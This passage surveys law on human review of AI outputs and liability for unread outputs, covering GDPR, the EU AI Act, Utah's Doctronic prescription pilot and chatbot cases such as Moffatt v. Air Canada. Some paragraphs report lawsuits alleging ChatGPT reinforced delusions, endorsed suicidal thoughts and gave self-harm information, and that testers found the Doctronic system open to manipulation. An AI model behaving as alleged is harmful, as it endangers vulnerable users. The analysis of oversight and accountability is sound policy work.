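An organisation can avoid the rules on solely automated decisions by involving a person, but that person's role must be more than nominal. Under the British Act, the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement". Organisations must consider how far the decision was based on profiling, the automatic assessment of someone's characteristics, and ministers can issue regulations on particular cases. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the person's involvement must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

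Courts may look at what the reviewers actually did. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered cases in which Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found that Uber had not shown their role to be much more than symbolic.

The most concrete definition comes from a draft law on clinical AI that Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted in November 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a licensed provider would have to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reached the patient, and be able to change or reject it. Five practices would not count as meaningful review:

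- checking only a sample of the outputs
- checking an output after the patient has received it
- confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete
- letting an output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- giving a clinician too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge each one

The supervisors who approve Caddy's drafts would probably meet this standard if they were clinicians and had time to read the guidance. Sample review would never meet it, and neither would a system that holds back only flagged outputs, because both let some outputs reach patients unread.

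The fifth item will be the hardest to enforce. A clinician with 240 messages to approve in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each, which is plenty for an appointment reminder but very little for a change of medicine. Someone would have to decide how many messages are too many, and a log of approvals wouldn't help, because reviewers so readily approve by habit. The proposal is for Utah's 2027 legislative session, so its wording may change.

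### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help decide who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They should also stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary training, authority and support.

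Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. An employer could comply by having staff monitor a screening system and step in when something looks wrong, although the GDPR might still require a person to take part in each rejection. The main exception is for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border authorities.

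The original Act applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A deployer should check the current official text for the date that applies to it.

Article 50(4) requires organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest to disclose that AI generated it. They are exempt if the text has been under human review or editorial control and someone also holds editorial responsibility for the publication. For example, a city council that publishes AI-written advice on flooding doesn't have to label a page if an official edits it and the council takes editorial responsibility, but it must label every page that has only been checked automatically.

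The exemption in Article 50 requires both review and responsibility, so having an unnamed contractor skim the pages wouldn't be enough unless a publisher took responsibility for them. A chatbot's private reply to one user is probably not "published" in this sense. Another part of Article 50 requires that chatbot users know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

### Health care in California and Illinois

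California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, creates a similar incentive. Clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The law does not cover appointment reminders or bills.

According to the law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman, the disclaimer has to stay on the screen throughout an online chat and come at both the start and the end of an audio message. A clinic can omit the disclaimer if its doctors read the drafts. However, doctors miss many errors in such drafts, so patients may trust a message without a disclaimer more than they should.

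Another California law, SB 1120, covers health insurers that use AI to decide whether to pay for care. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. The law requires a human check where a mistake would deprive somebody of treatment, but insurers can still let software approve straightforward claims.

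Illinois went further in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. A therapist may use AI to schedule appointments and to help with notes, though the client must consent if the session is recorded. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. AI may not conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, even if a therapist reads its messages. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

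A California clinic that stops reviewing its AI-written messages must add a disclaimer to them, but an Illinois practice that stops reviewing AI-written treatment plans breaks the law, however good its guardrails are.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has allowed a company to move from full review to sampling under contract. The *Utah Code* lets the state make agreements that allow companies to use AI despite laws that would otherwise restrict it. The best-known agreement is with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions for about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

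In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against prescription renewals by Doctronic's AI. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or supply controlled substances.

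A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system reads the label and checks a prescription database to see whether the dose has changed. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests. The system approves the renewal if her answers fit the clinical guidelines, and passes the case to a physician if they are complicated or worrying. The patient and the pharmacist, who knows that the renewal came from an AI system, can each ask for a physician at any point.

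Doctronic's agreement reduces physician oversight in three stages. It lists how far physicians agree with the AI as something to measure, but sets no minimum. The Utah Department of Commerce describes the same three stages for a second company, Legion, with pass marks for the first two.

| Stage | What physicians review | Agreement that Legion must reach |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Over 98% |
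| Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Over 99% |
| After that | A monthly sample (5–10% for Doctronic) | – |

A pass mark is better than none, but 250 cases are too few to prove much. Legion can pass the first stage with four disagreements, or 1.6%. By the method used earlier for clean samples, the true disagreement rate could then be as high as about 3.7%. Nine disagreements in the next 1,000 cases would lower that limit to about 1.6%, but in that stage patients may already be taking the medicine when the physician reads the case.

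Doctronic's agreement counts the first 250 patients, whereas Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes 250 requests in each group of medicines. The agreement sorts its medicines into at least nine groups, so counting by group would mean at least 2,250 reviews before the whole service could move past this stage. Counting by group is also much safer for less common drugs. If 4% of requests were for blood thinners, physicians would see only about ten of them in the first 250, far too few to judge how the AI handles a drug that can cause serious bleeding.

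### What has happened in the pilot

Doctronic's prescription renewal service started in January 2026. About three months later, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system, but the Office thought the system's guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely. In July, physicians were still reviewing every renewal and the company expected full automation soon, according to Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

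Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, physicians would have disagreed with six or seven recommended renewals per 100 requests. Doctronic publicly cites 97% agreement. Neither agreement rate would meet Legion's first threshold.

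Two careful doctors may disagree, so a reviewer's disagreement with the AI doesn't always mean that the AI was wrong. The slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. They also report that the system tended to be too cautious and that most disagreements involved mild risks. Agreement between doctors is a fairer baseline than perfection, though the reviewers in the early data were Doctronic's own physicians.

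Later figures in Nonalgorithmic show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. In 13 of the renewals reviewed, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over safety concerns. Ordinary differences of opinion are a less likely explanation when two doctors object independently. If they reviewed 600 renewals, 13 would be about 2%. At that rate, about 2,000 of every 100,000 renewals would raise such concerns once nobody was checking beforehand.

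Utah has tightened some conditions by removing one drug from the list and strengthening its requirements on health records. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. An independent evaluation has since begun, with ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor.

The AI's escalation rules can use only the information it has, so its access to patient records matters. Patients taking some of the medicines, such as levothyroxine for thyroid disease, need regular blood tests. The chatbot can ask whether a patient has had the test, but researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found no evidence in the public documents that it can see the result. They wrote, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A patient who says she feels fine may pass every check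 even though her last test, in a hospital's files, shows that her dose is wrong. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should depend on access to such records, and weighed the benefits against how much information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew prescriptions.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists three more pilots in the programme, for first prescriptions of acne treatments, for refills and for pelvic floor therapy plans. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three could eventually run without human review. A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal because no clinician has yet decided that the patient should take the drug.

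Under the draft law from November, sampling and after-the-fact checks wouldn't count as meaningful review, so a company could use them in place of prior review only under a temporary agreement with the state, with regular audits.

### A law firm that began by reading everything

In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had approved Garfield Law, the first law firm there to provide its services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its system drafts a polite reminder, then a formal letter, and then the court documents if the debtor still doesn't pay.

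The SRA asked the owners how they would check the quality of the work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. It also attached importance to three limits on the system:

- It can't propose case law, a subject on which language models often invent references.
- It takes no step without the client's approval.
- Named solicitors remain accountable for everything the firm produces, and the firm carries insurance.

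The founders planned to read every output at first and only a sample later. The first limit should still work then, because it removes a whole class of error instead of relying on someone to notice it. The client's approval is a weaker check, because a plumber who is owed £3,000 can easily tell whether a letter has the right amount, date and customer, but probably not whether it uses the right legal procedure.

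Garfield's work is also easier to check than Doctronic's. Most of the facts in a debt claim are in an invoice, and a mistake can often be corrected before the court rules. A patient's condition may have changed since her last appointment without any sign of it on the pill bottle. A regulator that applied the SRA's approach to medicine would need to consider what information the system lacks as well as what it isn't allowed to do.

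The SRA still required identifiable professionals to answer for the firm's work, even when they no longer read all of it. Utah went further by agreeing not to enforce certain professional rules against a clinician who is named as the prescriber but relies on Doctronic's AI and has no contact with the patient.

### The case for compulsory review

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It argued that patients who keep renewing a medicine without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that physicians were reviewing every renewal in the first phase and that the system had to prove consistently safe before the second phase. This answers the board for the current first phase, but the board's argument applies most strongly to the later phases.

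The American College of Physicians argues that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a condition is getting worse, and that high agreement rates alone don't show that a system is safe without a physician. This is a good objection because reviewers who see only what the AI sees may agree with it in every case and still miss the same blood test it missed.

Supporters of the pilot can reply that ordinary renewals often get little attention. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, and that most Utah counties are short of primary care doctors. A patient who can't get an appointment may stop taking their tablets. The choice between compulsory review and automation therefore depends partly on whether the patient would otherwise get a careful review, a hurried approval or no renewal at all. The pilot hasn't yet produced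 strong evidence on this, since Utah left most measurements of benefit to later phases.

Accountability is another argument for human review. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine involves "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as answers. A physician who signs a renewal risks her licence, which gives her a reason to refuse a doubtful one. How the law compensates harmed patients is a separate question.

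Compulsory review may also be sensible because regulators lack a better test. Minutes from the State of Utah record that the federation of state medical boards had written guidance on AI as a tool for clinicians, but none on AI that acts alone. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI systems should have to meet common standards before they practise medicine, and doesn't think an exam like the ones doctors take would be enough. Until such standards exist, requiring a physician's involvement at least prevents companies from setting their own standards.

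### Ben Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green examined 41 policies on government use of algorithms. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. All of them relied on people to catch the software's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people do badly.

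His second, more original argument is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it not only wastes the reviewer's time but also makes a flawed system look safe enough to use. Suppose a benefits agency buys software that wrongly accuses many claimants of fraud. The agency would have to defend the software's accuracy if nobody reviewed the accusations, but with a reviewer it can promise that an official makes every final decision. When the official approves a false accusation, the agency and the vendor can blame her, even though she had three minutes to review it and couldn't see how the software reached its result.

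Under Article 22, a decision is no longer solely automated if a person is meaningfully involved, and the applicant loses the special right to contest it. A lender that added reviewers who caught one error in seven, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, might reduce its errors only slightly while removing a legal protection. The tests for meaningful involvement are supposed to prevent this, but most of them concern the reviewer's authority, competence and information, not how many errors she catches.

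Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify why it suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it. Utah's stages partly meet this standard, because the company has to collect evidence before physicians reduce their role. But Perrone reports that the head of the licensing board and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news.

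The objection is much weaker against Illinois's ban on AI therapy conversations, because the ban doesn't rely on a reviewer to make the practice acceptable. The objection also doesn't show that removing reviewers is safe. A reviewer who catches only 15% of errors is still better than none, unless her presence makes everyone else less careful.

Lawmakers could address much of Green's criticism and still keep compulsory review by requiring any organisation that relies on reviewers to test them with planted errors and publish the share they catch. A lender that reported that its reviewers caught 14% of them would struggle to argue that those reviewers were meaningfully involved.

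## Who is responsible for an output that nobody read?

In the few cases decided so far, courts have usually held the organisation that offered an AI system to the public responsible for the system's false statements, even though no employee had read them. The model's developer, the guardrail's supplier and the user may still bear part of the loss, depending on the kind of claim and their contracts.

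Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer she has 60 days to dispute a charge when she has only 30, and the mistake costs her $900. If a reviewer approved the answer, the bank knows who let it through. Without a reviewer, several people contributed to the mistake and none of them noticed it. A developer trained the model, a supplier sold the bank a guardrail that correctly let the question through, a manager decided to stop reviewing answers, and the customer didn't check the terms on the bank's website.

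### Where the blame goes

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the human operator closest to it can take the blame despite having had little real control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although years of automated flying had given them little practice for such an emergency.

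A reviewer who has two minutes for each draft is in a similar position. The best reply to Elish is that blame and liability often fall on different people. In most countries, an employer must pay for harm that its staff negligently cause at work, so the customer would claim against the bank, whoever approved the answer. Some operators also deserve blame, such as a reviewer who had plenty of time and didn't read the drafts. This reply is right about compensation, but it doesn't help a reviewer who loses her job or licence over an error she had little chance of catching.

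Removing the reviewer can shift the blame for a bad output to the user, who is now the person closest to the system. A notice telling her to check the answer gives her a job she may be badly placed to do.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the opposite worry in 2004, that nobody would be responsible. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. The maker of an ordinary machine can foresee its behaviour because engineers chose the rules it follows. But a machine that learns develops its own rules from data, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it. Matthias concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible for some of the harm such machines cause, and he called this the "responsibility gap".

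Critics answer that a deployer doesn't have to foresee each mistake to be responsible for it. If tests show that a chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong, the bank knows to expect about 100 errors in tomorrow's 1,000 answers. It can't tell which answers will be wrong, but it can decide whether to switch the chatbot on. Similarly, a railway has to clear ice from its platforms even though it can't predict which passenger will slip.

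This answer seems right for ordinary errors, which deployers can measure in advance. It leaves nobody responsible only for failures that nobody had reason to expect. A more common problem is that each contributor can plausibly blame the others, and courts have had to decide which excuses to accept.

### A chatbot is part of the website

The best-known ruling concerns a bereavement fare. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for one within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but didn't get a refund.

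In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

Moffatt had to prove the five elements of negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and had lost money, because Moffatt would not have taken the trip at full fare. The airline had to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

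The airline's argument would have been strange even if a person had given the answer. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) summarises an essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes, so it should also be liable for mistakes made by software it uses instead.

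*Moffatt* carries little formal weight. In an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the case a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. The tribunal didn't explain what reasonable care would have involved, and Air Canada offered little evidence, relying on its contract terms without providing a copy. An airline that could produce its test results and its contract might do better.

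A German appeal court reached a similar result in May 2026. The chatbot of Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, had misrepresented the qualifications of the company's two doctors. According to the law firm Härting, in *A chatbot gone astray*, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) adds that the court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so the judgment was not final as of June 2026 (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026).

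Later that month, a Munich court ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. An overview had wrongly linked a publisher to subscription scams. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and should be liable only after someone notified it of an obvious violation. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* why the court disagreed. A list of links points to other people's statements, but the overview combined its sources into new claims that none of them contained, so the court treated those claims as Google's own.

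When liability begins matters a great deal to an organisation that no longer reads its outputs. The judgment, LG München I (2026), records that the publisher's lawyers complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form. The publisher said that a search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Google might not have been liable for any of those weeks under its own rule, but under the court's rule it was liable from the first false overview, before anyone complained.

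The Munich decision is a preliminary injunction, and Google can appeal. In June, another German court, LG Berlin II (2026), rejected a perfume company's trademark and competition claim over AI-generated search answers about imitation scents.

### California and the European Union

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This covers deployers as well as developers, and the wording is broad enough to include a guardrail's supplier if the guardrail is itself an AI system.

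The statute doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow, and defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The bank could argue that its customer would have missed the deadline anyway. It could also argue that it had no reason to expect the mistake, which might bring back Matthias's gap. This second argument will be difficult to make about ordinary false answers, because deployers have known for years that language models produce them.

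Fault can be shared. Suppose a clinic's chatbot gives a patient bad advice that leads to $100,000 in medical bills, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the clinic, 30% to the model's developer and 10% to the patient. The patient can recover $90,000. California lets an injured person collect all of the recoverable financial loss from any one defendant at fault, so if the developer has no money, the clinic has to pay the developer's $30,000 as well as its own $60,000.

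The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. National rules are due by 9 December 2026 and cover products that reach the market after that date. A manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product injures someone, even if the manufacturer was careful. The maker of a defective component, which could include a guardrail's supplier, can also be liable, as can a company that substantially modifies a system and puts it back on the market.

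An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a passenger who paid too much for a flight or a customer who missed a deadline. The Directive's preamble states that information is not a product, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous medical answer is a defect in the software or just false information. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, so most claims outside the Directive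 depend on national law.

### Allegations and rulings in the United States

The largest American cases concern violence, suicide and delusions. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases in February. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about methods of self-harm.

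*Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, one of the earliest of these cases, includes claims of both negligence and strict product liability. OpenAI can defend itself against the negligence claim by showing that it took reasonable care. Under strict liability, the family has to show that the product's design or warnings were defective, and care alone is not a defence. A guardrail would still be relevant to that claim because it affects how safe the product was.

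On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main allegation is that the company made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states also allege that some of its guardrails are easy to get around, and their examples of harm include poor tax advice. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

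These suits rely on consumer protection law, under which a company's own advertising can be used against it as evidence. If a company calls its chatbot "safe" because it has a guardrail, plaintiffs can compare that claim with the company's test results, so publishing the results would be wiser than making the claim.

Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* reports that the state treats ChatGPT as a defective product and is also suing the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

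These are all allegations, and the rulings so far have been preliminary. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The issue was whether the case could run alongside similar ones in state court. The same month, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a further hearing (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). Neither order decided whether OpenAI was liable for any harm.

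Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, has faced similar suits. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge accepted that the app could count as a product for claims about its design, and let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether they were liable. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's case against Character.AI as the first state action over an AI chatbot.

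Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and people with claims against a bankrupt company may recover only part of what it owes them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that Congress should impose a duty of care on chatbot companies and require child-safety tests, because no federal law specifically does so. The group campaigns for AI regulation, but the bankruptcy supports its argument that suing after the harm is not enough.

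### What a guardrail proves in court

A guardrail can help a defendant by showing that it took care, or hurt it by showing that it knew about the danger. American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A defendant is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an output check on answers about deadlines would cost the bank $30,000 a year, including the cost of false alarms. If the check would prevent 200 wrong answers that cost customers $400 each, it would save them $80,000, so the bank ought to buy it. If it would prevent only 50, it would save them $20,000, and the bank could reasonably decline. Juries rarely do this calculation, but it shows why both sides will want the bank's error rates.

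*Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in Georgia, shows how precautions can help an AI developer defend itself in court. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew made things up. In May 2025, the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the court's reply that a publisher isn't negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". The court also relied on expert evidence that OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors.

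Walters offered no evidence against the expert and admitted that he had suffered no actual damages, so a better-prepared claimant might do better. Goldman also points out that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard a court would judge it by. But American courts don't have to accept an industry's habits as good enough. In a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these owners responsible. A bank therefore can't assume that using a popular guardrail amounts to reasonable care.

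A guardrail's logs can also be evidence against the company that runs it. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI's system flagged hundreds of messages but that no action followed. If true, this would be evidence that the company could have known about the danger. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes a related allegation, that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. If it did, the company would find it hard to argue that blocking was impractical. Defendants without such a record are in a stronger position. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

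Not keeping logs in order to limit liability would be a mistake, because the organisation would lose its best evidence of care, and a court may regard the failure to monitor a known risk as negligent in itself. Fear of lawsuits is also a weak reason to delay improvements, because in US federal courts a claimant generally can't use a fix made after an injury to prove that the defendant was negligent.

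Burt and colleagues suggest that legal teams ask which risks a guardrail doesn't cover, what evidence shows that it works, and what happens when it fails. Dated answers to these questions would be much better evidence of care than an invoice for the guardrail. An organization is in the worst position if its guardrail detected a danger and it did nothing, because the detection then proves that it knew.

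### Telling users to check

Many deployers try to pass responsibility to users by warning them that AI can make mistakes. Such a warning helped the defendant in *Walters*, where the court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken ChatGPT's accusation as fact. The journalist had seen ChatGPT's disclaimers, knew from experience that it invented things, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

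Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that disclaimers will continue to carry this much weight as people trust AI more and rely on it at work. She adds that a similar claim in England might also fail, because the claimant would have to show serious harm to his reputation and the only reader didn't believe the statement. A court might decide differently if thousands of people had read the accusation and believed it.

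Other courts have been less willing to expect users to check. The tribunal in *Moffatt* saw no reason for customers to have to compare one part of an airline's website with another. In the Munich case, Google argued that users could follow the links. The Next Web's *A German court says Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* reports that the court compared the overview to a misleading newspaper teaser, which can be unlawful even if nobody reads the full article. It also cites studies in which only about 1% of users clicked a source in an AI Overview. If that rate applied to a bank's chatbot, about 99 of every 100 wrong answers would reach customers who didn't open the source.

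These decisions are easier to reconcile if one asks who suffered the loss. A warning can affect whether a user reasonably believes an answer, but the Munich publisher wasn't the user, so it had no chance to heed a warning before strangers read the claim that it ran scams.

A taxpayer who relies on GOV.UK Chat is in a harder position than Moffatt. LITRG reminds users that they remain responsible for complying with the tax rules, and advises them to take screenshots of the chatbot's answers. The man who was wrongly told that giving his sister a house would be tax-free had a gain of £100,000. If he pays the higher rate, he owes 24% of everything above a £3,000 allowance, or £23,280. If he carelessly leaves the gain off his tax return, the penalty can be up to 30% of the unpaid tax, or £6,984.

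The screenshot doesn't reduce the tax, but it may help him avoid the penalty by showing that he took reasonable care. The tax authority could reply that the app included an instruction to check the guidance. Recovering the tax itself would be even harder. British courts sometimes hold the tax authority to a clear assurance, but they expect the taxpayer to have disclosed all the relevant facts first. This answer also came from another department's chatbot, with a warning attached.

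This is a poor result for someone who used an official service for its intended purpose. The government could improve it at little cost by promising not to penalise anyone who can show they honestly followed the chatbot's answer. He would still owe the tax, but the warning would no longer leave him with the whole cost of the government's mistake.

### Contracts and insurance

Businesses can use contracts to divide a loss among themselves, but those contracts usually don't bind a stranger whom the output harmed. Many countries also limit the liability a company can exclude in its terms with consumers. In Britain, a business can't use its terms to avoid liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can't contract out of its liability to injured people.

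A deployer's contract with a developer often caps the developer's liability at the fees paid for the past year. Developers may promise to cover customers' losses from copyright claims, but that promise doesn't cover losses from wrong advice. A guardrail supplier's contract may contain a similar cap, and few buyers ask for more than a general promise that the product works. A bank could instead ask the supplier to guarantee a maximum miss rate on an agreed set of test requests, with a refund if the guardrail exceeds it.

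Insurance may cover part of the remaining cost. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are leaving businesses to pay for their chatbots' invented answers. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies, so a company that renewed without reading its policy may have lost cover.

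Suppose the bank's chatbot gives 1,000 customers the wrong deadline, and compensating each one costs $500. The developer accepts liability up to $60,000. The bank's insurance pays up to $300,000 after the bank has paid the first $50,000 of the remaining loss.

| Who pays | If the policy covers AI errors | If the policy excludes them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Insurer | $300,000 | $0 |
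| Bank | $140,000 | $440,000 |
| Total | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The exclusion more than triples the bank's share. If the developer also denies liability, as its terms may allow, the bank pays the full $500,000.

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla introduced a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than it did in initial tests. This is useful if a new version of the model starts getting deadlines wrong. But if a chatbot was wrong 10% of the time when the insurer tested it and its error rate hasn't changed, the bank should expect to pay for those errors itself.

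An insurer will probably also want to know the error rate, how the bank monitors it and who can switch the chatbot off. A bank that can't answer may pay more or fail to get cover.

### Decisions that need a named owner

When people review every output, they make many small decisions about what is good enough to send. Without them, a few people make those decisions in advance for every user, and an organisation should record who they are. A bank might divide them like this:

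| Decision | What the owner settles | Possible owner |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which subjects the chatbot may answer without a reviewer | Head of the service |
| Threshold | How suspicious a request must look before the guardrail stops it | Head of fraud and security |
| Accepted error rate | How many wrong answers the bank will tolerate on each subject | Executive who controls the compensation budget |
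| Monitoring | How many answers staff read, and who acts on what they find | Head of quality |
| Shutdown | What triggers a shutdown, and who carries it out | Duty manager |

The accepted error rate is the easiest of these to leave undecided, because nobody wants to sign a document that permits mistakes. But a bank that launches a chatbot has accepted some error rate whether or not anyone wrote it down. If the chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month about deadlines and the bank accepts 5 errors in 1,000, about 50 customers a month will get the wrong date. The executive who signs should be willing to defend that number to one of those customers and to pay for the harm.

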